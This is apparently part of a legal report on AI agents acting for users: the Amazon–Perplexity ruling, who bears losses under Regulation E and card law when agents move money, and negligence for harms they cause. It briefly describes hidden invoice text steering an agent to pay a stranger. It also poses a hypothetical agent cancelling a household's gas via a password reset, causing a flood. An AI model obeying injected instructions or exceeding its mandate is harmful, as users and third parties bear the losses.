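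Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short line of text that identifies the software making a request to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so allow Amazon to block it. Amazon still identified and blocked the Assistant once, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string.

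Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon alleged that failing to disclose the AI agent was computer fraud and a breach of its terms of service.

### The March injunction

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts while the case continued. At the hearing, she had called the decision close. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, and that the users' permission made no difference. The cost of the hours Amazon's staff had spent building tools to block Comet easily met the $5,000 requirement.

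Her answer on authorization follows *Power Ventures* closely. But in her short order she also assumed that Perplexity was the one accessing Amazon, and the appeal depended on whether that assumption was correct.

The injunction never took full effect. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reports that two appeals judges suspended it on 17 March until the court could hear the case. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that he added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

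### Why the court looked to the user

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents before.

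Smith first reasoned that the Assistant can't be the one that accesses Amazon. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" refers to a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". This is a narrower point than whether software can be a legal agent, which an earlier section covered.

That step alone doesn't help Perplexity much. The definition of "whoever" that Smith cited, from the federal firearms laws, includes companies, so Perplexity counts as a person. The court still had to decide whether Perplexity or the user was using the tool to get in.

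Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, arguing that nobody would say Apple has accessed Amazon when Safari fills in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. Perplexity added in a reply filed in May, summarised in MLex's *Perplexity says Amazon's case over AI agent a misfit* (2026), that building a browser and automatically answering its users' prompts is not intentional access. Amazon answered that Safari only displays pages, while the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

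The court applied the *Van Buren* definition of access as entry. Under that definition, the user enters Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but those activities "by themselves" don't amount to entry.

Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* mainly because the court there had assumed access without discussing it. Its opinion was almost entirely about authorization, though the wording implied that Power itself had reached Facebook's servers. Perplexity had also relied on a 2022 case about a browser extension that copied data Facebook had already sent to users. That comparison was imperfect too, because the extension collected data passively and the Assistant "appears to do more".

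Because there was no close precedent, the rule of lenity supported the result. Under this rule, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and they read this Act the same way in civil cases. The court also doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. If Perplexity's access was a crime, a person who asked the Assistant to buy paper might be guilty of aiding it or of conspiracy.

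Amazon's claim under California's computer access law failed for the same reason, but that reason is less convincing under the state law, which defines access more broadly to include causing input to a computer. Perplexity's servers determine what the Assistant does on the page, so Perplexity arguably causes the input even though the company never enters the system itself. Smith replied that the law still focuses on whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this is the user. That doesn't explain why a company that selects the clicks can't also be a cause.

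The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court considered this too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

### What the decision left open

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely, on the evidence so far, to win on access. It did not decide the question of authorization, so it did not hold that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. *Power Ventures* is still the Ninth Circuit's law on that question.

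Smith also noted that the decision doesn't cover a case in which new facts show that Perplexity controls the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It also doesn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods just yet".

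### The same assistant on the provider's servers

Now suppose Maya's assistant runs in a data centre. She stores her shop password with the provider and closes her laptop. The provider's computer then logs in and buys the paper. She has given the same instruction and permission as a Comet user, but the shop receives the requests from the provider.

| Set-up | Computer that contacts the website | Who accesses the website | Effect of telling the provider to stop |
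|---|---|---|---|
| Power's messages on Facebook | Power's, as the later court read the case | the court assumed Power did | users' consent no longer enough |
| Comet on Amazon | the user's | the user | court did not decide |
| AI agent on the provider's servers | the provider's | probably the provider | users' consent probably no longer enough |

The provider could still argue that Maya is the one using the tool, wherever it runs. Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, mentions a copyright case that would support this. Cablevision kept its customers' television recordings on its own equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. But recording a programme on request involves fewer choices than finding and buying a product. The Cablevision argument also doesn't show that the provider's computer stayed outside the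 shop's system, which was Perplexity's best fact.

In Goldman's contrasting example, Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, and RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each AI provider does for its users, and to treat the provider as the actor once its involvement passes a threshold that nobody can yet identify.

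It is odd for so much to depend on where the software runs, because the provider's AI model chooses the next step in both designs. If the model misreads a page and buys the wrong paper, the shop has the same problem either way. The ruling also gives providers a reason to work inside the user's browser session, which usually gives the website the least information about who is acting.

### Who should be able to refuse

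Amazon argues that the owner of a website should decide which software may access it. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted by MLex (2026), Amazon describes AI agents as "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" and says that website owners are best placed to guard against them. It also compares AI agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says should identify themselves and accept a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part.

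This matters to retailers because they are seeing more outside AI agents in their stores. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), writing for the law firm Ballard Spahr, present the ruling as an early guide to the legal responses open to them. A shop also can't set stricter rules for AI agents than for people if the agents don't disclose what they are.

According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity says that an AI agent has the same permissions as its user. It accuses Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and its advertising, since people who send software to shop see fewer ads. Amazon disputes this and says it is worried about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. But Amazon has a commercial interest in the outcome. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* notes that Amazon has its own experimental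 AI agent, "Buy for Me", which makes purchases from other retailers.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned with how far the statutes reach. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* says that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation. A criminal law that made every website's refusal binding would let private companies decide which software people may legally use with their own accounts.

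Amazon's request for disclosure seems reasonable on its own. Perplexity could easily add a line of text identifying its agent, which would give Amazon some of the information that delegated access provides. But Amazon wants the information so that it can block the software, and providers will have little reason to identify their agents if doing so gets them banned. Wu's proposed presumption in favour of AI agents, described in the previous section, would make disclosure less risky, but someone would still have to decide which reasons for refusing an agent are good enough to override the presumption.

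The delivery comparison is also imperfect, because a delivery app is a separate business that lists a restaurant's menu to the public, whereas Comet works for one customer who already has an account. The Safari comparison avoids that problem, but Safari doesn't choose what to buy, as Comet does.

### Since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. According to MLex, it argued that the panel had failed to defer to the lower court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court denied the request on 10 September and left the August ruling in place.

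On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could matter a great deal if the statement was about how those servers deal with Amazon, because the August ruling depends on that description. Amazon still has to prove the accusation, since a complaint is not evidence.

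Amazon began blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

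Meta's answer addresses the risk of a leak but doesn't settle who accesses the store. If Muse sends its requests from Meta's computers, it is more like the data centre example than Comet, and Amazon's request to stop would carry more weight.

### What the terms can do to the user

The message Muse users saw addressed them as customers. It said that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use", and that customers had agreed to those conditions. Constantin describes both of Amazon's moves in September as relying on contract law rather than hacking law.

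The shop has a simpler case against Maya under contract law than under the Act. If she promised not to use an AI agent and then used one, she broke that promise regardless of who "accessed" the computer. The shop would have to show that she agreed to the terms, which depends on whether the website presented them clearly and whether she did something to accept them, such as ticking a box.

The shop is unlikely to sue her, because damages for breach of contract compensate for actual loss, and the shop loses little over one box of paper. It can do more by refusing the order or, if its terms allow, closing her account. Amazon customers use their accounts to store payment details, track purchases and return goods, so losing an account could hurt them far more than paying a small award of damages.

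The ruling's reasoning also draws attention to the user as a possible defendant. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring computer access claims against users if they are the ones who access Amazon. Such a claim looks difficult for an ordinary breach of the terms, because Maya is entitled to use her own account and *Power Ventures* requires more than a broken term. Her position would be worse if the shop had closed her account and told her personally to stay away, and she then sent the assistant back under a new name. Criminal liability would raise further questions about intent, which a later section covers.

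The terms may not bind the provider, since customers, not the provider, accept them. A website could still sue the provider in tort for inducing customers to break their contracts, and the Ninth Circuit left tort claims open. The website would generally have to prove that the provider knew about the contracts and either meant to cause a breach or knew that one was practically certain. Amazon's repeated warnings to Perplexity would help Amazon prove knowledge, though they could not establish access.

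Goldman sees no easy answer for the user. If courts enforce every ban, people could face legal trouble for failing to check the terms of each website they visit. If courts ignore the bans, a website that has clearly refused AI agents has to rely on technical blocks. In the browser tests described earlier, those blocks worked poorly against software in a customer's own browser.

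## Who bears the loss when an agent moves money

When an AI agent moves money, somebody may lose it for good. US payment law already divides such losses between banks and their customers, including when a customer lends someone a card and the borrower spends more than the customer allowed. The main rules date from the 1970s, and they differ for bank accounts and credit cards.

### Bank transfers under Regulation E

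Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978. Regulation E, which implements it, covers most electronic transfers from a consumer's account, including debit card payments, and limits how much the consumer can lose to unauthorized ones. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits that apply after the loss or theft of an "access device", which means a card, code or other means of getting into the account:

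- A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft bears at most $50.
- A consumer who takes longer bears at most $500.
- If the consumer still hasn't told the bank 60 days after it sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer, there is no limit on liability for transfers made from then until the consumer does.

To charge more than $50, the bank must show that earlier notice would have prevented the extra loss. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, doesn't allow the bank to charge the customer more, and neither does a contract in which the customer accepted more liability.

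A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the access device to. The regulation's official comment applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is "fully liable" until they notify the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

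Suppose Maya gives her brother her debit card and PIN to withdraw $100, and he takes $800. Maya bears the loss of the extra $700, even though he had no actual authority to take it. If she tells the bank that evening to stop him and he takes another $500 the next day, the bank bears that loss. This rule depends only on whether she gave him the card and whether she had told the bank to stop him, unlike apparent authority, which depends on what the bank reasonably believed.

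Regulation E does not protect Maya's employer, because it covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes. Many business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted. If a business has agreed to a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the business may have to bear the loss even when a thief ordered the transfer. It can avoid the loss by proving that the thief was not an insider and did not gain access through a source the business controlled.

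### Whether an AI agent is a "person"

Suppose Maya asks her AI agent to pay a plumber $400 from her checking account. The agent misreads the invoice and sends $3,000.

Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation. Software is neither, but the company that provides it is an organisation. According to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access.

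If the AI agent is Maya's tool, she initiated the transfer herself. It can't be unauthorized, because no other person initiated it, so she bears the whole $3,000. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in the Perplexity case supports this view, because the court treated the user as the one accessing the website, though it was interpreting a different statute.

If the AI company initiated the transfer with a login Maya gave it, the company is in the same position as her brother. It went beyond what she allowed, and she still bears the $3,000 loss.

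Maya's best argument is that the AI company initiated the transfer but never received her access device. This argument might apply to an AI agent that works in a browser where she has already logged in, since she never gives the company her password. If that argument succeeded, the bank would bear the extra $2,600. But an access device includes any "means of access", and letting software into an open session probably counts as providing one. Maya would also have to explain why the company, rather than Maya herself, initiated a transfer that came from her own browser.

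The choice between these readings matters more once Maya wants the agent to stop. Colliander reports that Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop but it carried on by itself. If the AI company is a person Maya gave access to, her notice to the bank ends her liability for its later transfers. If the agent is a tool, the regulation has no rule for this case, because she has no other person's authority to withdraw.

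| Who initiated the transfer | $3,000 sent by mistake | Another $3,000 after Maya tells the bank to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Maya, using a tool | Maya bears it | unclear |
| the AI company, with access she gave it | Maya bears it | the bank bears it |
| the AI company, without access from her | the bank bears the extra $2,600 | the bank bears it |

Maya can ask the plumber to return the extra money, and she may have a claim against the AI company. Her bank probably owes her nothing for the first mistake.

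### The same $3,000 after a theft

Suppose instead that the AI agent makes no mistake, but a thief steals Maya's bank login from the AI company and sends $3,000 to another account. The thief has no authority to make the transfer, and Maya gets no benefit from it. She gave her login to the AI company, not to the thief, so the exception for lent access doesn't apply. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation E, took this view in 2021 of login details that hackers obtain from a third party.

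The amount Maya loses then depends on the dates:

- The thief sends the money on Monday, Maya discovers the theft on Tuesday and she calls the bank on Wednesday. She bears $50 and the bank bears $2,950.
- Maya learns on Monday that someone has stolen her login but doesn't call until Friday. The thief sends the money on Thursday. She bears $500 if the bank can show that a call by Wednesday would have stopped the transfer.
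- Maya ignores her statement, and the thief takes a second $3,000 seventy days after the bank sent it. She can owe all of the second $3,000 and up to $500 of the first.

So Maya may lose $3,000 if her software makes a mistake, but only $50 if a thief sends the same amount and she reports it quickly. This gives customers a reason to blame a hacker and banks a reason to blame the AI agent. The Act requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorized, and a log that contains only Maya's name will not help it much.

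The March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions conclusive unless they contain an obvious error. That clause probably can't relieve the bank of its burden of proof in a dispute over a consumer's account. Even accurate records would show only which instruction arrived, not who sent it.

A payment caused by a planted instruction falls somewhere between a mistake and a theft. If hidden text in an invoice leads Maya's AI agent to pay a stranger $3,000, she could argue that the stranger initiated the transfer through her software. The bank would compare her to someone who is tricked into sending money to a scammer themselves. Regulation E's liability limits generally don't protect that person.

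### Credit cards and the people who borrow them

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, and to zero when a thief orders online with only the details printed on the card. But use is unauthorized only if someone else uses the card without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder doesn't benefit. Someone who borrows the card and exceeds the cardholder's instructions may still have apparent authority, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

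In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), Martin lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. He had also asked American Express in writing not to let the account go above $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that a cardholder who voluntarily lets someone else use a card has authorized that use and must pay for all of it, so Martin was liable despite the $500 limit and his letter.

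The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reached a similar result in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). PHH had issued Towers a card for buying aircraft fuel. Towers let a pilot use it for some flights, but he also charged about $89,000 of fuel for charter flights that Towers had not agreed to pay for. The court found that he had apparent authority because fuel sellers could not tell the two kinds of flight apart from the card or the purchases.

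Suppose Maya gives an AI agent her card details to buy a printer for up to $400, and it buys a $3,000 laptop. Under the reasoning in *Martin*, she pays because she handed over the card. Under the *Towers* approach, a court would look at whether anything warned the shop. If the shop saw only her name and a valid card, it had no reason to suspect a $400 limit. The Act's definition refers to use by a "person", so the card company could also argue that Maya made the purchase herself with a tool. She would probably have to pay under any of these arguments, though she might be able to return the laptop.

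Maya should also read her card statements. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), the Second Circuit held that a cardholder who fails to check statements can create apparent authority for later charges, even by someone who got the card through fraud. If an AI agent makes many small purchases and she doesn't check them, she could lose a lot of money.

### How the banks responded

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks restricted outside AI agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let these agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, though customers can still give some data services read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has established who is liable for the payments they authorize. It also wants a human to approve any money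 leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase warned of thousands of "rogue agents" and will block outside agents until it has built its own protective tools.

The banks also have money at stake. Albu cites a report in which the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warns that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, compared with 0.1% for the average US checking account. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the banks' combined earnings. Their security concerns may still be valid, but a rule against all outside AI agents also excludes those that would find customers a better rate.

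The banks then changed their terms. Colliander gives this sequence:

- On 27 October, JPMorgan banned third parties from logging in with customers' credentials. A customer who lets an outside AI in anyway accepts all the risks and losses, including from actions the customer didn't intend.
- In mid-November, Citi made customers responsible even if the AI tool leaks their login or a hacker takes it over. PNC changed its terms the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.
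- On 24 November, Wells Fargo began treating an AI agent's instructions as if the customer had initiated and approved them. It has no duty to check the agent's authority, and the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds it.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank's summary for customers, says that requests made through an outside tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". Customers accept the change by continuing to use the service. The bank can also block particular tools.

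Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), customers authorize all actions their representatives take, "including those you did not want or intend", and are solely responsible for them unless the law prohibits this. The November version extends this approach from people to software.

Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an AI agent's access in time, keep proof and show it to the bank on request. Customers remain responsible until the bank receives notice. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a fair reason to require notice, as Regulation E also does, but a weaker reason to require proof, since the customer's notice already tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's instructions.

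### Whether the terms are enforceable

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act takes away much of the benefit a bank might get from such terms. An agreement can't waive a right the Act gives consumers, and as Benton explains, a bank can't use a contract to make consumers bear more of the loss from an unauthorized transfer than Regulation E allows.

The new terms may change little when an AI agent makes its own mistake, because Maya already bears the $3,000 loss under the two most likely readings of Regulation E. The terms would matter if a court accepted her argument that the AI company never received her access device. In that case, the bank could not make an unauthorized transfer authorized by calling it hers.

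Citi's terms have the least force after a hack. A thief's transfer is unauthorized even if Citi's agreement says otherwise, so Maya's loss is still $50 if she reports the theft in time. Citi could not charge her more by arguing that she was careless to trust an insecure AI tool or that she broke her agreement by sharing her login. A bank also could not rely on the claim that its terms simply describe the authority customers have given, because the customer gave the thief none. That claim may be true of an AI agent the customer chose.

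The proof requirement also conflicts with the regulation if a bank uses it to refuse a claim. According to Benton, customers can give notice in person, by phone or in writing, and notice counts once they have taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives it. A customer who phones to say that an AI company may no longer make transfers has given notice, even without a screenshot of the cancelled permission. Wells Fargo's May terms also gave the bank a "reasonable opportunity to act" on such a notice. For consumer transfers, that can't make the customer liable for transfers made after the notice.

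Colliander notes that both Wells Fargo and JPMorgan limit their terms to what the law allows. That limit may keep the terms lawful, but customers can't tell from it what they can still claim. A customer who reads that they are responsible for hacking losses may never ask for the money back.

Courts may also get few chances to correct this impression. Wells Fargo's May agreement sends most disputes to private arbitration and bars class actions, and a customer is unlikely to hire a lawyer over $3,000. Even so, Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers for financial firms think AI agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

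### What regulators have done

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, found in *Agentic AI Payments* (January 2026) that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents. It expected no quick change because the Trump administration wanted the technology to flourish. It suggested that the industry write private rules covering developers, shops and banks.

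Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions in October, according to Albu, and officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize software and who is liable when it fails. Their support for limiting access does not imply that they approved of terms that make customers pay for the losses. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers. California was already moving to fill the gap left by weaker federal oversight, an effort that PYMNTS's *California Moves Into Federal Consumer Protection Void Under Chopra* (2026) links to Rohit Chopra, a former director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

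An inquiry could help customers without settling whether an AI agent is a "person". California could object that the terms mislead people about losses after a hack, on which the federal rule is fairly clear. Making banks pay for an AI agent's own mistakes would probably require changing Regulation E or passing a new law.

### Signed records of what the user approved

Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve with better evidence. A bank may see what an AI shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference.

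Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 to provide that evidence. It records approvals in digitally signed documents called "mandates". The first published version had these:

- **An intent mandate** is for purchases that the AI agent will make while the user is away. The agent writes down in ordinary language what it understands the user to want, and can add permitted shops or products and an expiry time. The user then confirms and signs it.
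- **A cart mandate** is for one specific purchase. The shop signs the exact items and price, and the user signs the same list.
- **A payment mandate** goes to the payment network and the bank that issued the card. It shows that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

If Maya signed a cart mandate for the $3,000 laptop, she would find it hard to deny approving the purchase. If she signed only an intent mandate for a printer costing up to $400, the record would support her claim that the AI agent exceeded its instructions. Software could also check the purchase against the mandate before the payment went through.

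The record could change who bears a credit card loss. Under the *Towers* approach, a shop that received the $400 limit could hardly say it reasonably believed the agent could spend $3,000. Without apparent authority, the purchase might count as unauthorized use, and Maya would owe at most $50. A court following *Martin* might still make her pay, because she voluntarily gave the AI agent her card.

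A signed limit would do less for a bank transfer. The exception for lent access ends when the customer tells the bank that a person's transfers are no longer authorized. Maya could argue that sending her bank a $400 limit gave notice that larger transfers were not authorized. But the official comment describes ending someone's authority, not capping it, and a letter setting a cap did not help the cardholder in *Martin*.

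The signatures also can't prove that the mandate matches what Maya asked for. If she writes "$400 at most" and the AI agent changes this to "around $400", she may sign without noticing. The experiments on approval screens showed that people often accept requests that break their own limits. A thief with her unlocked phone might also be able to sign for her. Even when the record shows that the AI agent made the mistake, the protocol doesn't determine whether Maya, the shop, the bank or the AI company pays.

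### Protection that card companies choose to offer

Card companies can promise more than the law requires. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks have all waived the $50 that cardholders could owe for unauthorized use. The networks also offer chargebacks, which let a customer dispute a payment and recover it from the shop. Benton adds that if a bank's agreement with its customer includes the networks' limits, Regulation E requires the bank to honor those limits for debit cards.

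Zero liability for unauthorized payments doesn't help a cardholder if her AI agent's purchase counts as authorized. She needs protection that covers the agent's mistakes regardless of who counts as having authorized them. American Express is introducing Agent Purchase Protection, which extends the company's safeguards to transactions carried out by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. It comes with tools for letting AI agents pay with the company's cards and for checking that a payment matches what the user intended. Mastercard's Agent Pay lets approved AI agents make card payments, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

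Shops pay for much of this protection through fees on each card payment, so they have a reason to prefer cheaper methods. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that AI agents looking for lower prices may send payments over newer networks, including some that use stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). Those networks may offer no chargebacks, and the federal limits may not cover every crypto payment. An AI agent told to find the cheapest way to pay could therefore give up Maya's protection to save her a few dollars, without her knowing there was a choice.

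## Liability for acts the user did not foresee

Payment rules divide a loss between people who already deal with each other, but an AI agent can also harm a stranger. Suppose Maya goes away for two weeks in January, connects her assistant to her personal email and asks it to cut her household bills. The assistant resets her gas company password by email, logs in and cancels the supply. The heating stops, a pipe freezes and bursts, and the water ruins $20,000 worth of furniture in the flat below.

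Maya had not considered that her inbox could be used to turn off the heating. But her neighbour had no part in her arrangement with the software, so whether she was careless matters more here than the limits of what she authorized.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The neighbour would probably sue Maya for negligence. He would have to show that she owed him reasonable care, that she fell short of it, and that this caused the damage.

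A claimant would not have to show that the user could have predicted each step. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, meaning one of the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard example, an adult who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots someone, however strange the events that led to the shot. The adult is not liable if the child drops the gun on someone's foot, because the risk of a broken toe is not what makes it careless to give a child a loaded gun.

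Whether Maya could have foreseen the damage depends largely on how broadly a court describes the risk. Almost any damage is foreseeable if the risk is that software with access to an account might do some harm, but almost none is if the risk is that an assistant might cancel the gas through a password reset during a frost. A court would probably choose a description in between, such as the risk that an assistant trying to save money might cancel a service the home needs. A careful person could expect that, so the neighbour has a reasonable case.

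His case would be weaker if the assistant had broken into the gas company's billing system and caused the damage that way. Few people who ask for lower bills would expect a break-in. But what people can foresee changes with experience, and incidents such as the PocketOS deletion make it harder to claim that nobody could have expected an AI agent to use a credential it finds.

Foreseeable harm isn't enough for liability, because almost everything people do carries some risk. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is careless if

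```text
B < P × L
```

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an assistant given Maya's request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $20,000 flood. The expected loss is $20. Telling it to ask before cancelling anything would take her a minute, so leaving that out looks careless.

Judges rarely have such figures, but the formula shows how the position of the assistant's developer differs from Maya's. If 100,000 customers make similar requests, the expected loss is $2 million, so a $50,000 confirmation step is clearly worth building. The developer can also count failures across all its customers, while Maya may never have seen one.

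Negligence law covers only some of these disputes because many US courts reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial. Furniture ruined in the flood is property damage, so that rule wouldn't bar a claim for it. But a customer whose only loss after the PocketOS deletion was the price of another rental car might have no claim.

### The rule for employees

An employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer was careful. Lawyers call this respondeat superior. If a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the company pays, even if it told the driver to obey the speed limit. The company usually doesn't pay if the driver takes the van to the beach for the weekend, because that trip doesn't serve the company's purposes.

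If the same rule covered software, Maya would owe her neighbour $20,000 without any proof that she was careless. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) supports a version of this rule, arguing that people who use AI should answer for its risks much as principals answer for their legal agents, and that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with a program. This is persuasive for a delivery company that replaces its drivers with software, because a cyclist hit by one of its vehicles suffers the same injuries and the company still profits from the deliveries.

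The comparison is weaker for Maya. A worker is an employee if the employer has the right to control how they work, but the developer determines most of how Maya's assistant works. She is more like a customer who hires a removal firm, and customers generally don't have to pay for an independent contractor's carelessness. She also can't spread the cost over thousands of sales, as an employer can.

The rule is also hard to apply to software, because an employer's liability normally depends on a wrong by the employee, and software has no legal duties to breach. A court would have to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. It would also need a new test for when software is acting outside its work. The existing test excludes the beach trip because it served the driver's own purposes.

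Agency law may apply more readily to the software's provider than to the software itself. In *Mobley v. Workday*, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday as an "agent" of the employers that used its screening tools. The court did not find Workday liable, but its ruling suggests that a vendor may be directly liable for what its software does, alongside the business that uses it.

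### Holding the user liable for everything

The simplest rule would make users liable for everything an AI agent does under their credentials. Seng and Tan's view that the software's acts are the user's own tends to support this rule, and Wells Fargo's new terms adopt a similar one between the bank and its customers. The victim would know whom to sue, and users would have reason to be careful about which accounts they connect.

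But a credential shows whose access the software used, not who could have prevented the harm. Under this rule, Maya would pay the same whether she gave a reckless instruction or the developer released a faulty update overnight, so the developer would have less reason to test its updates. The rule would also be stricter than the usual one for lending a car. Unless a state statute provides otherwise, a car's owner isn't liable for a borrower's crash merely as the owner, but may be liable for lending the car to someone known to drive badly.

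### Holding the user liable for carelessness

The car example supports a narrower rule, under which users are liable only for careless delegation or supervision. Ayres and Balkin include such carelessness among their grounds for liability. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz thinks negligence may become the main basis for liability in these cases because courts can adapt it to the facts. The firm expects courts to look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the AI agent, monitored its output, kept people involved and responded to incidents.

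A household can do much less. Maya can't test her assistant the way a company can, but she can limit its access, tell it what to leave alone and read its messages while she is away. Requiring her to approve every step would be less useful, because people in the experiments described earlier approved many harmful requests. The standard will also change, and Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warn that oversight that seems reasonable today may look negligent once better practices are common.

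The main objection is that a careful user pays nothing. If Maya took every sensible precaution and the assistant still cancelled the gas, her neighbour would have to recover the $20,000 from someone else or bear the loss.

### Holding the developer or deployer liable

That someone could be the company that built the AI agent, or the deployer, meaning the business that put it into service and connected it to other systems. Ayres and Balkin compare a harmful AI program to a defectively designed product, for which courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. The neighbour could argue that a safer assistant would have asked before cancelling an essential service, and that the developer could have built one cheaply. The Ninth Circuit's Perplexity ruling left tort liability open, so it doesn't prevent such a claim.

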